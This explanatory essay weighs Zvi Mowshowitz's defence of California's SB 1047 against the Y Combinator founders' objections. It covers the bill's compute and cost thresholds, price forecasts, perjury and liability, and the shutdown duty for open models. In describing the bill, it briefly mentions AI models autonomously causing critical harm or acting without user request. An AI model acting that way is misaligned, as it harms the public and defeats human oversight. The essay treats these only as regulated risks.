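# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the Y Combinator letter against California's SB 1047

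## The bill and the founders' letter against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that train such models to plan in advance how to keep them from causing a catastrophe, test them, and certify to the state that they had done so. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February. Both houses passed it in August, and the governor vetoed it in September. In June, while the bill was before the Assembly (the lower house), the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 140 founders of AI start-ups wrote to legislators opposing it. They argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse, hold back open-source AI and drive talent out of California.

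Zvi Mowshowitz, who had read the bill line by line, answered that claims of this kind did not match its text. He writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill who was arguing with him at the time, called him "consistently thoughtful and probing" in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* and said he wrote well over 10,000 words a week. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *In Support of SB 1047* that Mowshowitz had written a great deal about the bill, strongly in its favour.

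### What the bill asked of a developer

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, is the fullest guide to the bill as it stood that month. It also includes the wording the committee wanted.

The duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". A model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) at a computing cost above $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A copy fine-tuned with less computing, or modified in some other way, counted as a derivative model, and the original developer's duties extended to it.

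What the developer had to guard against was a "critical harm", and the bill listed the kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- loss on the same scale from a model acting autonomously, in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it with the requisite mental state;
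- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill counted a harm only if the model caused or enabled it, and excluded harm that came from information already public. Most complaints about AI products, such as biased answers or faked pictures, involve harms far less severe than those the bill covered.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and all derivative models "controlled by a developer", a limit that is important in the dispute over open models.

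The protocol was the centre of the bill. It had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The developer had to specify tests and passing results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The protocol also had to explain how the testing accounted for changes other people might later make to the model, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. The developer wrote the protocol itself and sent a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, but did not need the division's approval to begin training. Senior staff had to answer for compliance. The developer had to review the protocol every year and send the division any changes within ten business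 days.

The bill required the developer, before using or releasing the model, to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make sure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. The bill prohibited commercial or public use if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor.

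The bill also required the developer to tell the Division within 72 hours about a safety incident, meaning an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Examples included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a model acting in a way no user had requested. The developer had to certify its compliance to the Division within 30 days of the model's first release and every year after that. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the annual certification under penalty of perjury. It had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient, and the steps the signing officer had taken to check.

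The Division's tasks included reviewing these certifications, accrediting auditors, publishing anonymized incident reports, and charging fees to cover its costs. A five-member board would supervise it, with one seat each for the open-source community, industry and academia. The state's Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and planned a public cluster called CalCompute. These provisions play little part in the dispute with the founders.

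### The versions of the text

Anyone who argues about what SB 1047 said has to say when. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions in seven months. The ones that matter here are these:

- 7 February: Wiener introduced the bill.
- 20 March to 16 May: the Senate amended it five times, and passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.
- 5 June: the first Assembly amendments added the $100 million condition and brought in "reasonable assurance" in place of a demand that developers "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger, as California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows in the print of that date.
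- 20 June: the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the bill, two days after its hearing.
- 3 July: further amendments narrowed the definition of critical harm and replaced the auditor's certificate with a yearly independent audit, again from 2028; the California Legislature's print marks both changes.
- 19 and 22 August: the last amendments, among other things, put the ordinary negligence standard of reasonable care in place of reasonable assurance.
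- 3 September: the legislature issued the final text, which the Assembly had passed on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August.

The rewrite of 20 June came within days of the founders' letter. Mowshowitz reported it the same day in *AI #69*, stressing that other lawmakers had made the changes and that Wiener had only some say in them. He thought most of the changes were minor and "roughly sideways". The exception was the removal of the "limited duty exemption", which had let a developer whose covered model was behind the frontier certify that the model lacked hazardous capabilities and so avoid most of the other duties. Mowshowitz saw the exemption as a protection for smaller developers and its removal as a step backwards.

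The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had told the committee that the exemption put developers in a catch-22, because they had to judge a model before training it but could not judge it without training it. Mowshowitz replied that nobody had to take the exemption. The wording of 5 June supports him, since a developer "may determine" that a model qualifies, and one who does not can still train the model by meeting the full set of duties. But the committee had a second reason, which he did not discuss. The bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, and if so, it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely.

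### The letter

Y Combinator is a start-up accelerator that funds young companies and advises them in their first months. It funded Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash, and by June 2024 about half of the companies it supported worked on AI. The firm is in Wiener's district and had not previously taken a public position on the bill. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). EA is effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risk that AI poses to human survival, and some of the groups backing the bill had ties to it. The supporters also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI.

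Y Combinator organised the letter, and its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, presented it as a quick grassroots response from "Little Tech". The signatories had founded AI start-ups, not Y Combinator itself. Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) gives more than 140 founders, while The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) gives more than 130, plus Y Combinator. The letter was addressed to Wiener and two legislators on relevant committees, and was public by 23 June.

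The letter was milder than some of the campaign around it. The founders thanked the legislators for earlier amendments and asked for a more balanced approach. Their general objection was that the bill might "inadvertently threaten the vibrancy" of the industry in California (quoted in ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*). The letter then listed four concerns.

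The letter's first objection appeared under the heading "Liability and regulation that is unusual in its burdens". The founders wrote that responsibility for the misuse of a language model should lie with whoever misuses it, not with the developer. They argued that developers cannot predict every application of their work, so holding them liable for unintended misuse would stifle innovation and deter investors. In a sentence that both opponents and defenders of the bill went on to quote, they wrote that because of the penalty of perjury, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They added that no other product carries such a standard of liability.

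The founders' letter treats two complaints as one. The first is about who is liable when a stranger uses a model to do harm, and the second is about whether the officer who signs a certification risks prosecution. These complaints depend on different clauses of the bill, so a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

Their second concern was that the bill's metrics would go out of date as the technology changed. The bill identifies dangerous models by a number of operations and a sum of money, which works only as long as those numbers track danger.

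The third was the shutdown duty and its effect on open source. The models the founders called open source are more exactly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot shut down copies running on other people's machines, so if the law requires it to be able to shut down every copy, publishing the weights becomes impossible or reckless. The Chamber of Commerce had made the same case to the committee at more length, complaining that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable "for downstream uses over which they have no control". Start-ups had a practical reason to worry as well as a principled one, since many of them build on models that larger companies give away. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) led with the growth of open-source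 AI and the fear that the bill would "undermine competition".

The letter's last objection concerned the bill's "vague language" and the loss of talent. Founders who cannot tell what a law requires of them may prefer to work elsewhere, and the letter warned that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". The Markup thought the founders went further here than Meta and Google, which had written in their own letters about deterring innovation and an unfavourable jurisdiction.

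The Y Combinator letter is easy to confuse with another from the same weeks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, posted a coalition's letter to Wiener and the legislature, and Geek News Central printed passages from both letters on one page. The coalition objected first to the limited duty exemption, which it read as requiring developers to guarantee, before training began, that their models would not be misused. It also objected to the cost of following official guidance and to the Division's fees. These are the coalition's arguments and should not be attributed to Y Combinator's signatories.

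The difference between the two letters is weak evidence that the founders were responding to the 20 June version of the bill. That version was current by the time their letter circulated. It abolished the limited duty exemption, which is not among their four concerns. But their thanks for earlier amendments would fit the changes of 5 June just as well, and more than 140 signatures take time to collect, so some of the founders may have signed with the older wording in mind. It is fairest to judge the letter against the 20 June text and to consult the 5 June text where the two differ on a disputed point.

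The choice of version hardly matters for perjury, since both required certification under penalty of perjury. It matters more for the metrics, because the earlier text fixed the computing thresholds and the committee gave the Division power to revise them from 2027. It also matters for shutdown. The text of 5 June covered copies and derivative models on any machine held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, with an exception for some licences that the Chamber found "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The committee replaced this with a simpler test of whether the developer controlled the derivative model.

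Wiener answered on 1 July in an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also campaigning against the bill. He thanked both for their engagement but titled the letter *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The statements he quoted included the founders' sentence about jail.

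## Whether the bill reached small developers

### Where Mowshowitz answered

Mowshowitz answered the founders' letter by name in a single paragraph of *AI #70*, the issue of his newsletter that followed the committee's rewrite. He gave the founders credit for saying that the bill's drafters had acted in good faith, but wrote that all four of their concerns "misstate the practical implications of the bill in alarmist terms". He did not address the concerns individually or quote the bill to rebut them. He read the letter as asking the state to drop the bill and encourage open-source software, when the founders could have proposed fixes to particular clauses.

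In *AI #71*, Mowshowitz spent even less time on Y Combinator. He grouped it with Andreessen Horowitz among those he said were making bad-faith attacks, and pointed readers to Wiener's letter of 1 July. He said the claims were still false, but did not explain why.

He gives his reasons in two pieces that never mention the founders' letter but answer similar claims from other people. *AI #69* came out on 20 June, just before the letter became public. He wrote the long *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) in August, when the bill was close to its final form. The *Guide* quotes the bill's definitions and duties, restates them in plain English, and then answers objections under headings such as "False Claim" and "Moot Claim", seldom naming who raised them. He thought many objectors were honestly confused because they had never read a bill this closely before. He also accused Andreessen Horowitz and Meta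 of leading a campaign to spread false information, an accusation that the bill's text can't confirm or refute.

### The two thresholds

Mowshowitz's main argument was that "this law does not apply to you, at all" unless you train a model with at least $100 million of computing or use a great deal of computing to fine-tune a model that expensive. The two exceptions he noted were some whistleblower protections and the duties of firms that rent out very large computing clusters.

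The bill covered a newly trained model only if it met both conditions. A model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP but only $80 million of computing was not covered, nor was one that cost $120 million but took 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train the model, not salaries. Developers could reasonably assess that cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

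Very few of the young companies that Y Combinator backs could spend $100 million on training a model. Even much better-funded start-ups were well short of the bill's computing threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Inflection-2 took 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 about 2 × 10^25, a tenth and a fifth of the threshold. So Mowshowitz was very probably right that nearly all of the signatories would have had no duties under the bill. He allowed for exceptions, writing in the *Guide* that "all but a handful of startups" were not trying to build models on this scale. He also thought it odd to describe the bill as a gift to big technology companies when Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. A start-up could still suffer indirectly if a large company stopped releasing the open models that the start-up builds on.

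### The fine-tuning rule

Mowshowitz's argument was weaker on fine-tuning in June. Under the committee's text, responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed from the original developer to the fine-tuner once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This threshold replaced an earlier one, set at a quarter of the computing used to train the original model.

Mowshowitz explained in *AI #69* that if the threshold for making fine-tuners responsible for their models is too low, Meta is not responsible for what others build on its models, and if it is too high, someone can build a model on top of Meta's and blame Meta for it. Start-ups that fine-tune therefore had reason to want a high threshold.

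The June version of the rule on fine-tuning had no minimum cost. Mowshowitz wrote in the same issue that the bill did not cover developers who spent less than $100 million, which was true for companies training new models but not for those fine-tuning existing ones. The August amendments added a minimum of $10 million, counting only what the company itself spent on computing for fine-tuning.

An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly an Nvidia H100 (the standard AI chip of 2024) running at 40 percent of its peak speed. In an hour it does 1.44 × 10^18 operations. At that rate 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million. Four imaginary firms would come out like this:

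| Firm's spending on computing | FLOP it buys | Text of 20 June | Text of late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, fine-tuning a covered model | 1.4 × 10^24 | not covered | not covered |
| $30 million, fine-tuning a covered model | 2.2 × 10^25 | not covered | not covered |
| $60 million, training a new model | 4.3 × 10^25 | not covered | not covered |
| $150 million, training a new model | 1.1 × 10^26 | covered | covered |

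If the price of computing halves, the firm spending $30 million on fine-tuning buys 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and both texts cover it. The firm spending $60 million on a new model stays uncovered however far prices fall, because it spends less than $100 million.

The June version of the bill gave small fine-tuners no such protection. If computing became ten times cheaper, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $4 million, and a company spending $5 million on fine-tuning would have had to write a safety protocol, pay for audits and certify its compliance, just as Google would. If computing became about 21 times cheaper, the rule would also have covered a firm spending $2 million. The Frontier Model Division could have raised the threshold from 2027, but nothing required it to keep small firms out, as the August floor later did. The risk was distant, because a company could only come under this rule by fine-tuning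 a model that was itself covered, and in June 2024 no publicly known model was.

Mowshowitz saw little need for a minimum fine-tuning threshold. Some opponents had argued that the Division could lower the threshold to zero and so make all derivative models illegal. He replied in *AI #69* that such models would be covered, not illegal, that courts would throw the decision out, and that nobody had a motive to make it. He wrote that a minimum might go in "purely so people don't lose their minds". The minimum, once added, fixed a real gap. By August he was listing the complaint as "moot or false", though "moot" is fairer to those who had made it in June.

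### Andreessen Horowitz's case that start-ups were covered

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed opposing argument in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, before the bill included the $10 million floor. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

The letter began by calling the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because even early-stage start-ups had training costs that "routinely exceed this threshold". Its evidence was that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill counted only the computing used to train one model, and companies spend money on many other things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three AI companies spent on research computing over about a year with what they spent on the final training of the models they released.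 Final training accounted for about 10 percent of the spending at OpenAI, 23 percent of $141 million (roughly $32 million) at the Chinese company MiniMax, and 12 percent of $216 million (roughly $27 million) at its competitor Z.ai. Both Chinese companies spent more than $100 million on research computing, but by these estimates neither trained a model that cost close to that much.

The firm's claim that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost was true on 2 August. But the firm also said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. This confuses the models the bill covered with the people who had duties under it, since the original developer had the duties for a lightly modified copy.

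The investors also expected the thresholds to cover more and more companies. They noted that three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP, up from none 16 months earlier, and that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. They compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone.

The three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4, are poor examples. None of them was a fine-tuned version of a covered model, so the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations did not apply to them, and Epoch AI estimates that all three are well below the training threshold of 10^26. The smartphone comparison is better because it shows what happens to a rule that counts only operations, as the fine-tuning rule still did when the firm wrote. It does not work against the training threshold, which also required a training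 cost of more than $100 million.

### Numbers that age, and who may change them

The founders' complaint that the bill's metrics would go out of date was a more general version of this point, and Mowshowitz partly agreed with it. In the *Guide* he wrote that the numbers were guesses, like a speed limit, and that anyone who writes rules has to pick some. The drafters had tried to avoid a fixed number. An early version of the bill also covered models as capable as those that 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024, and critics hated it. When the drafters proposed letting officials adjust the threshold, critics predicted that the officials would lower it. The fixed sum of $100 million was received much better. *AI #69* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who advised on the bill, as saying that opponents of AI laws object that a flexible standard is too vague, a precise number is too rigid, and a number that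 regulators can update invites capture by industry. Mowshowitz accepted that these are all real problems and that "each can be right some of the time".

The founders' objection overlooks how each threshold's reach would change over time. As chips and training methods improve, $100 million buys a more capable model, so increasingly capable models escape the bill. The *Guide* lists this as a worry for people who found the bill too weak, and it is a good reason to doubt that the bill would have kept covering dangerous models. But it helps small companies that train their own models. Before August, only the fine-tuning threshold would have come to cover smaller developers over time, as the founders feared.

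Dean Ball was more worried about who would control the thresholds. Mowshowitz called Ball's criticism of the June changes the best he had seen. He reported in *AI #69* that Ball expected the new powers to end up serving special interests, with officials lowering the computing thresholds and restricting the number of auditors, who could then charge what they liked. In *AI #70*, Mowshowitz described this as an argument from public choice theory, which studies officials as people with interests of their own, and complained that it would count against almost any regulatory agency. Others shared Ball's worry. The law firm Orrick (2024) told its clients in July that the Division's yearly reviews "may expand the applicability of the bill", and Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill set no limits on how the Division used this power.

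Mowshowitz replied that an auditor would only check whether a developer had followed its own plan, which ordinary audit firms could do. A lightly traded prediction market he had set up gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000, or half a percent of the smallest training budget the bill covered.

His answer on thresholds was better. If officials lowered the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 100, every model would meet it, but the $100 million condition would still exclude the same companies. Officials could not change the dollar amounts without a new law. Few people seem to have understood this. Someone told him of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered.

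The August amendments abolished the Division and, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, moved its power over computing thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. If 10^26 FLOP cost less than $100 million, lowering the threshold would not have covered more companies, as Mowshowitz said. If it cost $139 million, the agency could have lowered the threshold to cover models that cost between $100 million and $139 million.

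### The price forecast

In the *Guide*, Mowshowitz presumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, and he was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million. The rental price of the chip in the illustration would have to fall below $0.48 an hour to meet the $10 million forecast, and below $1.44 to meet the $100 million one.

Rental prices rose instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By November the median price without a long contract was about $3.39, according to one aggregator cited in Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026). Newer chips do more work in an hour, but they have also become more expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows that the median for the newest group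 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips in that group changed over time.

The answer also depends on how precisely the chips calculate. Training with 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones roughly doubles an H100's speed, and *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, suggests that 8-bit is now probably the standard for the largest models. With the chip again running at 40 percent of its peak, the costs are:

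| Price per chip-hour | Precision | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | 16-bit | $163 million | $49 million |
| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | 8-bit | $82 million | $24 million |
| $3.39 (no long contract, November 2026) | 16-bit | $235 million | $71 million |
| $3.39 (no long contract, November 2026) | 8-bit | $118 million | $35 million |

The $10 million forecast looks clearly wrong, since even the cheapest case costs more than $20 million. The $100 million forecast, which he was very confident about, could be right or wrong.

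Other estimates are just as divided. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer on the California law that came after SB 1047, puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and cost about $490 million at roughly $2 an hour. That is about $98 million per 10^26 FLOP, or $116 million at the March 2026 contract price. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of peak, and even under their cheapest assumptions 10^26 FLOP costs about $120 million.

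SemiAnalysis points out that companies rent most chips under private contracts at unpublished prices, so the "average market price" in the bill would have been open to argument. A developer near the threshold might have had trouble working out whether the bill covered it. Mowshowitz had seen this problem in June, when he wanted the Division to publish official prices.

The failed forecast also makes Ball's objection stronger than Mowshowitz allowed. At 2026 prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs far more than $10 million. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to reach fine-tuners who spent anything above the $10 million floor, although the *Guide* says that officials "cannot expand the definition in any meaningful way". That would have covered the imaginary firm spending $30 million, but no decision by the agency could have reached a firm spending $2 million or $9 million.

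### Who has passed 10^26 FLOP

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have crossed the line, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI's list from the middle of that year has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only two of those with an estimate are above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch marks as speculative. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the line, whereas *SB 53 FAQs* names OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed it.

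Anthropic has very probably joined them since. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10^27 FLOP for its Mythos model, and *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) sets out how the company would comply with SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. That makes three developers for which there is some public evidence. The true number is probably higher, because companies seldom disclose their training compute and Epoch could not estimate it for Google's recent models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts five to eight companies under SB 53, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but that law also has a revenue criterion. Brookings also says that no current model has reached 10^26 FLOP, which conflicts with Epoch's estimates.

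Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one), and more than 200 by 2030. One company can account for several of these. Epoch also warned that a fixed threshold would become hard to work with as the count grew, which supports the founders' complaint about metrics. However, SB 1047's $100 million condition would have removed the cheaper models from the count.

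xAI is the nearest thing on the list to a start-up that the bill would have reached. Investors valued it at $18 billion in early 2024, about a year before it released Grok-3.

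## Whether developers risked prison and open models were banned

The founders' letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. It also said that the bill's "kill switch" and safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development", in the words Wiener quoted in his reply of 1 July. Mowshowitz rejected both claims in *AI #70*, along with the rest of the letter. His only specific remark was that the bill already gave open source special treatment.

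### The perjury clause

The bill's 20 June text required a senior officer to sign a yearly "certification under penalty of perjury of compliance with the requirements of this section". Those requirements included duties that depended on judgement, such as having reasonable safeguards and not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person who certifies something under penalty of perjury commits perjury by wilfully stating "as true any material matter which he or she knows to be false". Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640* (2025), the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to certify falsely. A defendant who mistakenly believed the statement was true is not guilty.

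By this definition, the founders' claim about jail is wrong. Suppose an officer certifies that the company ran its tests and found no unreasonable risk, and criminals later use the model in a way nobody had thought of. The attack would not make the certificate a lie. But an officer who wrote that outside experts had repeated the tests, knowing they hadn't, would commit perjury even if nobody ever misused the model.

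Wiener made the same argument in his letter. He called the claim about jail "categorically false" and a scare tactic, and compared the certification to a tax return or an application for a driver's licence. He wrote that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model, and harms that result from it are not perjury. In August, Mowshowitz wrote more generally in the *Guide* that lying to the government on a form is usually a crime, and that people in this debate were treating routine features of the law as outrageous.

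Other opponents made the claim more carefully. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047: What You Need to Know* warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division "could land a developer in jail for perjury", which is true if the misrepresentation is deliberate. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison. It suggested that a developer might face a perjury investigation if a criminal wrote his own malicious code and got only an innocent-looking email from the developer's model, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. But a prosecutor would still need to show that the developer's certificate contained a false statement, and the email would not show that.

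The bill added one more document to those that Californians already sign under penalty of perjury, but it did not change the definition of the crime. In the digest printed with the 5 June text, the California Legislature's lawyers described this as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury", which makes the change sound worse than it was.

### Swearing to something uncertain

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, had a better objection. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he asked how a team was supposed to work out whether it met the bill's requirements and then swear that it did. One of his examples was the duty to use means "appropriate in light of the risks" to protect a model against misuse and unsafe modification. Leading researchers disagree about what would be appropriate, so even an honest and careful officer might not know whether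 the company complied.

California law gives this worry more support than Wiener's letter suggests. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a known falsehood, so a person can commit perjury by flatly asserting something without knowing whether it is true.

The courts read this rule together with section 118, as Justice Fourt explained in *People v. Bass* (1959). Bass, on trial for possessing narcotics, had testified that a doctor prescribed them, but the doctor denied ever seeing him. Bass appealed his perjury conviction, saying he had been drunk at the time and had relied on the prescription form. Fourt answered that Bass had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly", and distinguished him from a witness who makes an honest mistake or is justified in believing what he says.

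An officer who signed the certification without looking at the test results would have taken a real risk. One who had looked could qualify the statement, and the bill required an account of the remaining risk and of the officer's checks. An officer who wrote "we ran these tests, got these results and believe the remaining risk is reasonable" would have stated a belief and the grounds for it. Honest officers therefore had little reason to fear prison, though Ng had found a reason for them to word their certificates carefully and perhaps to pay lawyers to help.

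The objection had been stronger in April 2024, when the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to certify a "positive safety determination", an early name for the limited duty exemption, with a certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The 5 June text relaxed the standard and excused good-faith errors about the exemption if the developer promptly reported them and stopped running the model. On 20 June the committee removed the exemption, along with the certificate and the rule on good-faith errors.

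In August the legislature removed the penalty of perjury. Developers still had to submit a statement of compliance, now to the Attorney General, but as the *Guide* notes, "There are no criminal penalties."

### Civil liability

According to Silicon Republic, the founders also argued that people who misuse a model should be held responsible for the harm, rather than its developer. Existing law already put more responsibility on developers than that, since anyone who harms others by failing to take reasonable care may have to compensate them. Wiener pointed out that people could already sue a developer of any size if its model caused or contributed to harm.

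He called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than this. He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had then occurred.

Wiener was right about who could sue, but wrong that a suit required a catastrophe. Under the 5 June text, the Attorney General could sue over any violation. A court could issue an injunction or order the deletion of a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but it could impose a civil penalty without either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the remedies the same way in its summary of the rewritten bill. For a violation from 2026 onwards, a developer that spent $100 million on a model and never wrote a safety protocol could have owed up to $10 million even if no one was hurt. In August, the legislature limited these fines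 to cases of harm or imminent risk, which Mowshowitz called "a huge change".

The comparison with existing law is also misleading because the bill added to existing liability. It preserved all existing remedies, so victims could still bring their own negligence suits, and the Attorney General could also ask the court to award them damages.

The larger change was that developers would have had duties before anything went wrong, whereas a negligence suit normally comes after an injury. The bill would also have produced evidence for such suits. The *Guide* argues that a written safety plan helps a victim show that a company was careless, and helps a careful company show that it was not. Under the June text, the Division would have drafted jury instructions about how rigorous the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols.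 The August text put similar factors in the bill itself. The founders were therefore right that the largest developers would face more legal risk, though only for breaching duties that the letter hardly discussed.

How much a developer had to worry about other people's misuse of its model depended on what it meant for the model to "enable" a harm. Under the 5 June text, a harm counted only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee thought this test excluded too many harms. For example, if a robot stabbed many people, the harm might not count because the robot's maker could have used a knife instead. The committee put in a narrower exclusion for harm from information that was already public.

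This gave the Chamber of Progress's email example some force as an argument about civil liability. Anyone can write a deceptive email, so the harm would probably not have counted under the 5 June wording. It might have counted under the 20 June wording, because a newly written email is not public information and the model did in some sense enable the attack. Even then, the damage would have had to reach the scale of a critical harm, and the developer would have had to breach a duty. The August amendments dealt with the example by requiring that the model "materially" enable the harm.

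### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Mowshowitz complained that people took "reasonable assurance", the standard in the June version of the bill, to mean proving that nothing would ever go wrong. The bill ruled out that reading but did not define the term further, so a developer could reasonably wonder how much assurance was enough.

Reasonable care, which replaced it in August, is the standard that courts already use in negligence cases. It requires people to act as an ordinarily prudent person would in the circumstances. In the *Guide*'s example, a driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with the headlights off has not taken reasonable care. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk it reduces, so a developer does not have to take every conceivable precaution.

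Mowshowitz considered reasonable care a more relaxed standard and a compromise. It is still vague, but he thought the alternatives were worse for developers: strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was, or a government checklist. He also worried that the standard could be too weak, because courts look at what is normal in an industry, and the whole industry might be reckless.

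### The shutdown duty

The fear that a shutdown duty would ban open models had some basis in the early drafts. The definition of a full shutdown changed as follows:

| Version | What the developer had to be able to stop |
|---|---|
| Before 5 June | the model and all copies and derivatives on machines held by "a person" |
| 5 June | the same, but only on machines held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator, and with an exception for some licences |
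| 20 June | training, the covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Late August | training, and any covered model or derivative controlled by a developer |

Because "a person" could be anyone, a cautious lawyer might have read the early wording as requiring the developer to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's laptop. Wiener wrote that he believed the bill had never required this and that the amendments only made the point "crystal clear". He may well have intended that, but the early wording was not clear. The exception added on 5 June was for licences that the developer did not grant "on a discretionary basis". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains it as a response to the worries of open-source developers.

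By the time the founders' letter circulated, the shutdown duty no longer threatened open models. For derivatives, the 20 June text limited the duty to those "controlled by a developer". It counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer did not have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The committee added that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware, so that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The one remaining problem was that the limit did not apply to the covered model itself. The California Legislature's final text applied it to both.

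Mowshowitz argued that the critics "have that backwards" and that the shutdown duty favours open models. He was right about that duty, because a company must be able to turn off every copy of a model whose weights it keeps private, but only its own copies of one whose weights it publishes. He called this a "free pass" and thought it might be a serious problem for the world, since nobody could recall an open model that turned out to be dangerous.

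### Testing a model that anyone can change

The founders had complained about both the safety tests and the kill switch. In his answer on open source, Wiener addressed the kill switch and the seats the open-source community would get on advisory bodies, but not the tests.

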